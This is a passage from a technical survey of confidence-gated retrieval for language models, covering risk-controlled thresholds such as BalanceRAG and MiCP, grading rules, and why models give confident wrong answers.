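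### Estimating the gain

The gain from retrieval is hard to measure, especially at high confidence. In the top band, 12 rescues and 9 harms leave a gain of 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.46 points. A sample of 1,000 labelled questions in that band is therefore too small to show whether retrieval helps. Separating the gain from zero by two standard errors would take more than 9,000. The problem is worse when errors are weighted heavily, because the decision then depends on very small gains.

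A calibrated confidence score gives a₀ but not a₁. Ning and colleagues had a model forecast its chance of success with and without searching on 1,632 questions, most of which require combining several facts. They corrected the forecasts using 120 other questions. The corrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.180, compared with 0.215 for predicting the average success rate every time.

The same forecasts were almost useless for predicting the gain from searching. That gain varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21 points, but every predictor built from the 120 questions explained less than 2% of the variance. Training on up to 1,100 questions didn't help much. A designer can still apply the cost rule to the average gain in each confidence band, but if that average hardly changes with confidence, the gate will do little better than a fixed policy.

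Ning and colleagues also evaluated a self-check based on agreement. The model answered twice without searching, and the system searched only if the answers differed. The answers agreed 65% of the time, which saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching. But the two answers used 2,210 tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. At the prices in their example, the self-check was worse than always searching by the equivalent of 1.25 points of accuracy.

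An average gain can also hide large differences between questions. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had GPT-5.5 describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chats. Its average score was 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it searched every time. At that rate, gaining the equivalent of one fully correct answer takes about 100 searches, or $1 in fees at OpenAI's price of $10 per 1,000 searches. With perfect hindsight, searching for only 39% of the entities would have raised the score to 0.94.

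### When recalibration matters

Recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, so a threshold re-tuned on the new scale lets the same answers skip retrieval. Dong and colleagues checked 50 combinations of setting and score and found identical decisions in all of them, even though recalibration greatly reduced the expected calibration error. For Qwen3-8B, the error fell from 0.33 to 0.06 on TriviaQA and from 0.65 to 0.03 on Natural Questions. Some recalibration methods give neighbouring scores the same value, which can remove a few possible thresholds, but none of them improves the ranking.

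Recalibration does matter when the designer compares the score with a number that wasn't fitted to the scores, such as a cost ratio or a maximum error rate. For example, a threshold of 0.7 keeps errors among the accepted answers below about 30% only if the scores are calibrated.

Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, measured the effect of switching from raw to calibrated confidence while keeping the threshold at 0.7. Three models answered 1,852 HotpotQA and 605 MuSiQue questions and stated their confidence, first with no documents and then after each of three fixed batches of passages. Chhikara stored all the answers and replayed them as if a system were deciding when to stop retrieving. The system returned an answer once confidence reached 0.7 and otherwise read the next batch. If confidence was still below 0.7 after the third batch,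 it withheld the answer.

Both versions of the policy used the same stored answers and passages, so only the confidence scores differed. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for raw confidence and the second for calibrated confidence.

| Model | Questions | Right, share of all questions | Right, share of returned answers | Answers returned | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
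| Mistral Small 4 | HotpotQA | 42.1% → 46.3% | 42.1% → 83.1% | 100% → 55.7% | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| Mistral Small 4 | MuSiQue | 15.9% → 3.3% | 15.9% → 45.5% | 99.7% → 7.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HotpotQA | 70.7% → 78.7% | 70.9% → 89.0% | 99.6% → 88.5% | 0.44 → 1.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MuSiQue | 45.6% → 28.9% | 49.9% → 80.3% | 91.4% → 36.0% | 1.16 → 2.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | HotpotQA | 60.9% → 75.9% | 60.9% → 79.9% | 99.9% → 95.0% | 0.42 → 1.40 |
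| Qwen3-235B | MuSiQue | 41.7% → 38.8% | 43.7% → 59.5% | 95.4% → 65.3% | 1.10 → 2.14 |

With raw confidence, a threshold of 0.7 did little to keep out errors. On HotpotQA, at least 93% of Mistral's answers skipped retrieval, and the error rate among accepted answers was 58%. With calibrated confidence, that error rate fell to 17% and the skip rate to at most 19%.

The returned answers became more accurate in all six cases, but the share of all questions answered correctly rose only on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue it fell for every model because the system withheld so many answers, many of them right. Mistral would have got 54.9% of the MuSiQue questions right if it had read all three batches and always answered, compared with 3.3% under the calibrated policy. Always reading three batches gave the highest overall accuracy in all six cases, although the passages included those supporting the right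 answer, which real retrieval often misses.

One cause of the withheld answers was that Chhikara fitted the calibration to answers given before any retrieval. At that stage, it cut the calibration error from 26–44 points to 2–2.5, but after the third batch it made calibration worse for all three models. Mistral's stated confidence was then at least 90% for most questions, and 79% of those answers were right, but the calibration lowered their average confidence to 56%, well below the threshold. A gate that makes only one decision, before retrieval, avoids this problem.

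Calibration kept the scores in the same order, so raising the raw threshold would have returned the same answers. The experiment therefore compares a loose threshold with a strict one, and calibration helped by showing how loose the first one was. Even with calibration, a threshold of 0.7 didn't guarantee 70% accuracy, and Mistral and Qwen fell short of it on MuSiQue. Chhikara had fitted one calibration to both datasets together, and MuSiQue is much harder than the other.

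### Scores bunched near the top

Moving the threshold has no effect if no scores fall between the old value and the new one. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, describes his system, which stores corrections to a model's knowledge outside the model. When a question arrives, the system retrieves possible corrections, and a verifier scores whether each one applies. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions because the verifier was already scoring wrong corrections above 0.97.

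The verifier judged retrieved items, not the model's own closed-book answers, so this is not direct evidence about self-checks. But a self-check can have the same problem. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, put almost all its answers in the 90–100% confidence band. A designer can detect the problem by counting how many answers skip retrieval at several thresholds. If the count barely changes until the threshold is almost at the maximum, the designer has very little choice over how many answers skip retrieval.

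Singh had more success with the gaps between scores. If the best candidate gets 0.99 and four unrelated ones get 0.98, the high top score means little. A classifier that relied mostly on such gaps predicted whether retrieval had found the right correction, with an AUROC of 0.96 on a dataset it had not trained on. But a fixed rule that always used the retrieved correction produced equally good final answers. The first-token margin applies a similar idea to closed-book answers by comparing the model's top two choices, but Singh didn't test it.

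## Can the error rate of accepted answers be guaranteed?

A designer can guarantee that the error rate of accepted answers stays below a chosen limit, but only with a stated probability and only for questions similar to those used to test the system. Researchers call this risk control, and neither a cost rule nor a retrieval budget provides it. The designer runs the system on questions with known answers, counts the errors among the answers it accepts, and tests whether the true error rate is likely to be below the limit.

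### A single test

Suppose the limit is 10%, and a gate accepts 200 answers to labelled questions, of which 12 are wrong. The observed error rate is 6%, but this could be luck. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the designer would expect 20 errors, and the chance of seeing 12 or fewer would be

p = P(Binomial(200, 0.10) ≤ 12) = 0.032

If the true rate were above 10%, the chance would be even smaller. A designer who accepts a 5% risk of approving an unsafe threshold can therefore certify this one. With 13 errors, an observed rate of 6.5%, p would be 0.057 and the threshold would fail.

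The same calculation can give an upper bound on the true error rate, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. Here it is 9.5%, the highest error rate at which 12 or fewer errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring. *COIN* (2025) applies this bound to systems with one threshold and picks the loosest threshold whose bound stays within the limit.

The 95% confidence means that if many designers ran this test on an unsafe threshold, each with a new sample of questions, at most 5% of them would approve it.

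### Why strict limits need so much data

Finding no errors in a small sample of accepted answers is only weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted answers is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The table gives the number of accepted answers needed to certify a given limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

| Limit | No errors seen | One error | Two errors |
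|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If the gate accepts 40% of questions, reaching 299 accepted answers takes about 750 labelled questions. Certification takes more accepted answers if some are wrong. With five errors, an observed rate of just under 0.5%, certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes about 1,050 accepted answers.

Some conformal methods need fewer labelled questions because they give a weaker guarantee. They limit the error rate on average over all the samples a designer might have drawn, but state no confidence level for the sample actually drawn. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which covers reasoning problems, gives the minimum for one of these methods as 1/α − 1 questions, where α is the error limit, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 questions.

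No amount of data helps if too many of the highest-scoring answers are wrong. In one of that paper's tests, on mathematics problems with a 5% error limit, the system abstained on every question at every sample size because Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, had too often given the same wrong answer in all its samples.

### Testing many thresholds

Testing 100 thresholds and keeping the loosest one that passes raises the chance of choosing one that passed by luck. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds this way in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, aiming to keep the error rate of accepted answers within 10%, with a 5% risk of exceeding it. On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 11% of 500 trials. The team attributes this to the small calibration sample of about 586 questions. But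 the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size, so the search over thresholds is a likelier cause, along with chance variation in the test questions.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. With 400 candidates and a total risk of 10%, each candidate's test is allowed a risk of 0.00025. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% then takes at least 79 accepted answers with no errors, instead of 22 without the correction.

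The problem is worse with two thresholds because there are more combinations to try. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use two thresholds for a model that judges other models' answers. The model answers from memory if it is confident, searches the web if not, and abstains if it is still unsure. They prove that the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Their main version searches many pairs without a correction, so the proof does not cover the pair it selects. They report a corrected version separately.

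### BalanceRAG step by step

Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, apply risk control to a retrieval pipeline with an early exit. Their method uses an uncertainty score u₁ for the closed-book answer and u₂ for the answer written after retrieval. Low scores mean high confidence. With thresholds t₁ and t₂, the system

- returns the closed-book answer if u₁ ≤ t₁;
- otherwise retrieves, and returns the new answer if u₂ ≤ t₂;
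- otherwise abstains.

The designer lays out many pairs (t₁, t₂) on a grid. For each pair, the method counts the accepted answers M and the wrong ones K in the labelled data, and computes the p-value from the binomial test:

p = P(Binomial(M, α) ≤ K)

BalanceRAG avoids the full Bonferroni penalty by passing the accepted risk, or significance budget, from pair to pair. It uses 40% of the labelled questions only to choose a promising starting pair and runs the tests on the rest. The starting pair gets the whole budget. If it passes, the budget moves to the two neighbouring pairs, one with a slightly looser t₁ and the other with a slightly looser t₂. If a pair fails, its budget is not passed on.

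Suppose the limit is 10% and the budget is 0.10. (The counts are invented.)

| Pair | Accepted | Wrong | p-value | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pair | 200 | 12 | 0.032 | 0.10 | Certified |
| Looser t₁ | 230 | 16 | 0.071 | 0.05 | Not certified |
| Looser t₂ | 240 | 14 | 0.015 | 0.05 | Certified |

The procedure now moves the 0.05 from the pair with the looser t₂ to that pair's neighbours, and continues until no remaining pair passes its test. Neighbouring pairs accept mostly the same answers, so safe pairs tend to lie together on the grid, and this search can reach many of them. By default, the split gives equal budgets to all pairs that are the same number of steps from the start.

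Finally, the method selects the certified pair that accepts the most answers. This choice needs no further correction, because with at least 90% probability every certified pair is within the limit.

### Results on three datasets

Jia and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used half of each dataset to set the thresholds and half to test them, repeating this for 100 random splits. They measured uncertainty by semantic entropy over 20 sampled answers.

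The next table compares BalanceRAG with a system that retrieves for every question and uses one certified threshold to decide whether to answer. Each pair of counts shows the number of correct answers from BalanceRAG, then from constant retrieval. The number of test questions varies by model, so counts can be compared only within a cell.

| Model | TriviaQA, 12% limit | Skip rate | SQuAD, 12% limit | Skip rate | Natural Questions, 17% limit | Skip rate |
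|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,907 / 1,907 | 28% | 1,649 / 1,785 | 16% | 510 / 565 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,702 / 2,490 | 62% | 1,821 / 1,896 | 22% | 595 / 623 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,718 / 2,759 | 32% | 2,031 / 2,075 | 29% | 802 / 806 | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,629 / 2,706 | 30% | 1,905 / 1,973 | 28% | 769 / 777 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,774 / 1,532 | 37% | 1,591 / 1,617 | 7% | 531 / 562 | 15% |
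| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,430 / 2,198 | 51% | 1,819 / 1,831 | 8% | 753 / 760 | 22% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1,430 / 1,401 | 34% | 1,374 / 1,411 | 7% | 536 / 584 | 12% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1,091 / 987 | 52% | 1,097 / 1,143 | 10% | 413 / 430 | 2% |

On TriviaQA, BalanceRAG returned more correct answers with five of the eight models and skipped 28–62% of lookups. On the other two datasets, it returned 0.5% to 10% fewer correct answers with all eight models and skipped far fewer lookups. Retrieval was unusually good in these tests because the team built the document collections from the datasets' own evidence. On SQuAD, for example, retrieval cut Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 32% to 12%, which left little reason to skip it.

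BalanceRAG can also fail to find any certified pair. It found none with Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA at a 10% limit, while constant retrieval returned 2,505 correct answers. The starting pair may be the cause, because the search cannot continue if that pair fails.

Another set of tests measured the effect of the correction. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with a 10% limit, over 500 splits. Adaptive-RAG and Self-Route are earlier systems that choose how to answer each question but never abstain.

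| Method | Accepted error rate | Questions answered | Splits within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RAG | 15.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-Route | 13.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Loosest pair under 10% in the labelled data | 10.2% | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Bonferroni correction | 7.8% | 51.9% | 100% |
| BalanceRAG | 8.9% | 71.8% | 94.2% |

Choosing the pair that looked best on the labelled questions exceeded the error limit in about 60% of splits. BalanceRAG stayed within the limit in 94.2% of splits, above the guaranteed 90%, and answered far more questions than the Bonferroni version.

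The limits were lenient. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 14.8% when it retrieved for every question and never abstained, so it would have met the 17% limit without any thresholds. The strictest limits tested were 10% on TriviaQA and SQuAD and 15% on Natural Questions, so the results give little evidence of whether a system could meet a limit of 1% or 2%.

### A cap on retrieval

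BalanceRAG can also limit how often the system retrieves. It then computes two p-values for each pair, one for errors and one for retrieval, and the pair passes only if the larger one does. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and a 15% error limit, adding a 20% retrieval cap raised the exit rate from 59% to 77% and reduced correct answers from 2,727 to 2,599.

The reported retrieval rates seem to count only answers the system accepted after retrieval. Under the method's rules, the system retrieves for every question that does not exit, including those on which it later abstains. With Llama 3.2 3B and the same cap, 53% of questions exited, so the system must have retrieved for the other 47%, but the reported rate is 13%. A designer with a hard limit on lookups would also need to count lookups that end in abstention.

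### Spreading an error budget over several turns

Some systems search repeatedly and need to decide after each search whether to stop. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called MiCP. It uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers designed to include the right one with a chosen probability.

In its basic form, conformal prediction scores how poorly the right answer fits the model's output on each labelled question. With 99 labelled questions and a 10% error limit, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. For a new question, the method returns every candidate answer that scores at or below this threshold. If the new question resembles the labelled ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of scoring within the threshold.

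At each turn, MiCP retrieves passages, samples 15 answers and groups those with the same meaning. It stops if the answers agree enough to meet that turn's threshold. If it reaches the last turn without stopping, it adds "Can't Answer" to its answer set. Stopping early is therefore a mistake if no sample so far is right, because the set will contain neither the right answer nor "Can't Answer".

MiCP sets each turn's threshold using labelled questions whose right answer has not yet appeared. If a turn's error rate is 2%, the threshold should wrongly stop about 2% of those questions. The rates have to satisfy

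Σ (1 − cₜ) × αₜ ≤ (1 − c) × α

Here αₜ is the error rate allowed at turn t, cₜ is the share of remaining questions that the model can answer at that turn, and c is the share of questions whose right answer appears at any turn. Suppose α is 10% and c is 80%, so the budget is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. If 60% of questions are answerable at the first turn, allowing a 4% error rate there uses 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 and leaves 0.004 for later turns. Using most of the budget at the first turn lets more easy questions stop early but makes the later thresholds stricter. MiCP tries many such splits on a separate set of questions and keeps the one that best balances the number of turns against the number of correct answers.

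Zhou and colleagues tested it with up to three turns and 300 test questions per dataset. The figures are averages over error limits from 5% to 25%.

| Dataset | Turns, Qwen3.5-9B | Turns, Gemma 2 9B | Turns, GPT-4o mini | Answers in set, Qwen3.5-9B | Answers in set, Gemma 2 9B | Answers in set, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.49 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Natural Questions | 2.62 | 2.84 | 3.00 | 19.6 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
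| HotpotQA | 2.56 | 2.78 | 2.50 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.78 | 2.55 | 2.29 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| MuSiQue | 2.71 | 2.80 | 2.87 | 43.3 | 24.9 | 19.6 |

The sets met the promised rate in nearly all tests. Early stopping saved 41% of turns with Qwen on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come from templates, but at most 17% on the other four datasets. Early stopping can't skip the first lookup, because even the first answers use retrieved passages.

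The guarantee is also much weaker than a limit on wrong answers. A set of 43 candidates can satisfy it even if the user can't tell which one is right. A person asking a factual question usually wants one answer, and MiCP's guarantee doesn't cover that answer.

### The guarantee covers all accepted answers together

BalanceRAG limits errors in single answers, but its limit applies to closed-book and retrieved answers combined. Suppose a system returns 600 closed-book answers, 13% of them wrong, and 400 retrieved answers, 5% of them wrong. That makes 78 + 20 = 98 errors in 1,000 answers. The combined error rate of 9.8% is within a 10% limit, although the rate for closed-book answers exceeds it.

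This pooling partly explains why BalanceRAG accepts so many answers. Jia and colleagues also tested a stage-by-stage method that certifies the closed-book threshold first and the retrieval threshold second, so each group must meet the limit. At the limits in the eight-model table, this method found usable thresholds for all eight models on TriviaQA but returned fewer correct answers than BalanceRAG. It found none on SQuAD, and on Natural Questions it found them only for Llama 3.1 8B. A designer who wants a guarantee specifically for answers that skip retrieval may have to accept very few of them.

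Protecting other groups also reduces how many questions the model answers. When Salem and colleagues certified separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, Qwen3-4B stayed within the 10% limit in all 500 trials but answered only 48% of the questions, down from 85% with one threshold.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many right answers the system withholds either. A system that always abstains makes no errors.

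### The questions and the system have to stay the same

The binomial test assumes the labelled questions are a random sample of the questions the system will face. If they aren't, the guarantee doesn't apply. In one test by Salem and colleagues, raising the share of hard questions from a third to a half pushed the error rate above a 10% limit in 47% of trials.

Changing the system has the same effect. When the team kept the threshold but changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate of Qwen3-4B's accepted answers rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. With new labelled answers, it fell to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered also fell, from 67% to 36%.

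A change in the documents matters too. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) made retrieval harder by adding distracting passages to a test based on SQuAD. When the threshold used only the final answer's score, the retrieved passage failed to support 31.7% of the accepted answers. Including a measure of retrieval quality brought that share close to zero.

### Who decides that an answer is right?

A certificate limits only what the designer has chosen to count as an error. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) states this directly for retrieved answers: it certifies risk relative to a declared annotation rule. BalanceRAG's default rule counts an answer as right if a text-similarity model gives it at least 0.7 against the reference answer. Two other rules gave quite different error rates on TriviaQA:

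| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book | Llama 3.1 8B, retrieved | Qwen2.5-7B, closed-book | Qwen2.5-7B, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.7 | 20.2% | 14.8% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Each answer implies the other | 23.5% | 19.8% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 12.8% | 26.9% | 19.2% | 25.2% |

Retrieval helps both models as measured by the similarity rule, but it more than doubles Llama's error rate as measured by the judge, which also accepts partly correct answers. BalanceRAG can produce a valid certificate under any of these rules, but a designer would choose different thresholds depending on the rule.

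A scoring rule that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous than one that rejects right answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), one person, helped by ChatGPT, reviewed 150 responses that exact matching had graded. The reviewer judged that 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong were right, and confirmed all 64 marked right. The sample was not random, so these shares do not apply to the whole test. A rule this strict makes the system abstain too often but doesn't hide errors. With a lenient rule, the true error rate can exceed the certified limit, for example if text similarity accepts a wrong date because the rest of the sentence matches.

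### The price of the scores

Jia and colleagues report that BalanceRAG uses fewer tokens than constant retrieval, but their count excludes the tokens used to compute the uncertainty scores. The default score requires 20 sampled closed-book answers for every question, and another 20 with four passages in the prompt for each question sent to retrieval. At the GPT-6.2 Sol prices used earlier, one short closed-book answer plus 20 samples would cost $16.80 per 1,000 questions, $2 more than a paid web search with a short answer.

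A score from the token probabilities of one answer avoids the multiple samples that semantic entropy needs, but it ranks answers less well. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA and a 10% limit on the error rate, BalanceRAG answered 70% of questions with such a score and 84% with semantic entropy. The error rate stayed close to the limit with both scores, so the weaker score mainly made the system abstain more often.

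## Why do models give some wrong answers with high confidence?

A self-check measures how strongly the model favours an answer, and a model can strongly favour a false one. Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions and answers 40% of them without retrieval. If 95% of those 4,000 answers are right, 200 are wrong. Requiring a higher confidence score before skipping retrieval lowers that error rate only if the wrong answers tend to score lower than the right ones.

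### Four sources of confident error

The first three rows of this table are illustrations. The fourth is a real case from an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Source of the error | Question | Wrong answer | Why it can pass a self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falsehood in the training text | Can people see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? | Yes | Many texts repeat the myth |
| A fact that has changed | How many known moons does Saturn have? | 82 | The number was right in 2020 |
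| A false premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | A specific year | The answer fits the question, but he won only one |
| A wrong answer although the model can give the right one | What is the national animal of Greenland? | Arctic fox | The wording of the prompt tipped the model towards another answer |

Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training text as one cause of hallucination. Later training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A myth that survives may well get a higher confidence score than an obscure truth because it appeared more often in the training text.

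Outdated answers are hard to catch because everything the model learned about the subject may support them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) treats outdated knowledge as a cause of error separate from missing facts and faulty reasoning. It also criticises tests that record only whether an answer is right, because they score a confident error the same as a hedged one.

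When a question contains a false premise, a self-check that scores only the answer may never examine that premise. Developers can test separately whether a model resists false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists this resistance alongside factual accuracy and reports that the model beat earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. Retrieval doesn't always help with false premises, as the question about Lionel Messi's supposed second World Cup showed.

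### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Two related papers, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), examine the fourth source. Both tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all open models from 2024, on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

The researchers first tested whether a model knew an answer. They asked it each question six times, with three worked examples before the question. The model always chose the most likely next token in one attempt and chose with some randomness in the other five. They counted the answer as known only if all six attempts matched the reference. In *HACK*, the models passed this test on about 66% of TriviaQA questions and 31–35% of Natural Questions. They failed all six attempts on most of the rest.

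*HACK* then repeated the known questions with different introductions. Some told the model to be accurate, and others imitated a hesitant user, a child with a school project, or students who only needed a pass mark. The models now gave wrong answers to 4–6% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

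Six matching answers could still be a consistent guess, so Simhi and colleagues used steering to test the distinction between known and unknown questions. Steering adds a set of numbers to the model's hidden states to move them from the pattern typical of wrong answers towards that of right ones. It supplies no new facts, so it should mainly help when the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% on unknown ones. This supports the distinction, although steering failed on most errors of both kinds.

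Both papers measured certainty with the probability of the first answer token, the first-token margin and semantic entropy. For each score, they chose the threshold that minimised

wrong answers rated certain + right answers rated uncertain

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* set their certainty thresholds using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made the thresholds stricter than the natural mix would have. Even so, 10–40% of the errors on known questions counted as certain in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and 9–43% did in *HACK*. The table gives this share for some of the *HACK* results.

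| Score | Questions | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, chat version | Gemma 2 9B, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| First-token margin | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| First-token margin | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.7% |
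| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% | 24.0% |

These percentages overstate the problem for a gate. Out of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, a model can answer about 660. If it still gets 5% of those wrong, and gives 20% of those wrong answers with high confidence, it makes about 7 confident errors. A similar calculation for Natural Questions gives about 10. Neither count includes confident errors on questions the model can't answer at all. Those are probably more numerous, since the model fails on about 300 of every 1,000 questions in TriviaQA and 600 in Natural Questions.

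High-confidence errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al.) found that, of the high-confidence errors that occurred under at least one of two prompt introductions, 7–36% occurred under both, compared with 2–13% for randomly chosen errors. *HACK* found a similar gap across seven types of everyday prompt. Still, most high-confidence errors under one introduction did not recur with high confidence under another.

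Training a model for chat seems to make the problem worse. About 20% of Mistral's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about the same share of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Using a larger model didn't help. Errors from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma had confidence scores as high as those from the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly higher.

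Methods that reduced errors in general were much less effective against high-confidence errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, abstaining when sampled answers disagreed missed more of these errors than abstaining when token probability was low or entropy was high, but every method missed a substantial share. *HACK* found that prompts asking the model to reflect on its answer did worst on high-confidence errors, and certainty thresholds did second worst. Probes did best, particularly one trained on extra examples of these errors.

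### Why a second look by the same model misses errors

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90%. Five samples will all repeat the error 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and at least four will repeat it 92% of the time. Taking 100 samples would only give a more precise estimate of the 90%. The samples come from the same memory as the answer they are meant to check, so their agreement shows only how strongly the model favours that answer.

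Different confidence scores also overlap because they draw on the same model's memory. Gabriel and Wang found a correlation of 0.54 to 0.76 between first-token confidence and agreement in meaning, which helps explain why combining the two added so little. They warn against expecting first-token confidence to catch falsehoods that the model gives a high probability.

A critic, which is a second prompt asking the same model to look for mistakes in its answer, has the same limitation as the claim check in the tiered pipeline because it can compare the answer only with the model's own memory. Consistent with this, Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged their own answers less well than options written by people.

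*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that combines agreement between answers with a critic. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and otherwise abstained. The test covered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and four leading models from late 2025.

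The published figures are each model's accuracy and its accuracy minus its error rate. The error rates below are the first figure minus the second, so rounding could put them off by about a point.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Wrong among returned answers, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 25% |
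| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 37% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. If a gate used this rule with GPT-5, it would skip retrieval on about 56% of the questions, and a quarter of those answers would be wrong. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so the error rate would be lower on everyday questions. A second check would probably remove a much smaller share of the remaining errors, because the model has already repeated them once.

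These results show that repeated errors are still common in models much stronger than those in *HACK*. They don't show whether the models could have answered correctly if the questions had been worded differently.

A different model would often not make the same mistake, at least on questions that both can answer. *HACK* reports an overlap of only 9–16% between two models' errors on such questions, compared with 29–47% between two prompts for the same model. The paper describes the denominator for the two-model figure as all questions both models know. That cannot be right, because each model got only 4–6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong. The denominator was presumably the questions that either model got wrong. Independent errors would then overlap by about 2–8%, so the models shared somewhat more errors than chance would produce.

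The overlap may be larger for myths and outdated facts, because different models learn from much of the same text. *HACK* didn't have one model judge another's wrong answers, so its figures don't measure how many errors a separate critic would catch.

### Does training reward confident guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training makes some false answers unavoidable, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing. The first claim builds on a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which shows that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions.

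The newer proof connects writing an answer to a simpler task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a test set in which half the items come from error-free training text and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities do the sorting: an answer counts as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong answers. Without prompts, the result is

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

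V is the number of valid answers. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output passes the cut-off and how often the training text does. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364 (the wrong dates), so V/E is about 0.005. If the model sorts 10% of such items wrongly and δ is close to zero, at least about 19% of what it writes will be wrong.

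This explains why a model produces false answers, but not why those answers get high confidence scores. The proof gives a useful bound only when δ is small, as it tends to be after the first stage of training. A well-calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday should spread its probability over many dates. Any date it picks should then score low, so a gate would send the question to retrieval.

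Later training may turn such guesses into confident errors. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The difference between Mistral and its chat version fits the same pattern.

The second part of the argument is about how benchmarks score answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Such scoring can rank a less reliable model higher. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

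Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how its answers will be scored. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0, then an answer with probability p of being right is worth giving when

p − L × (1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

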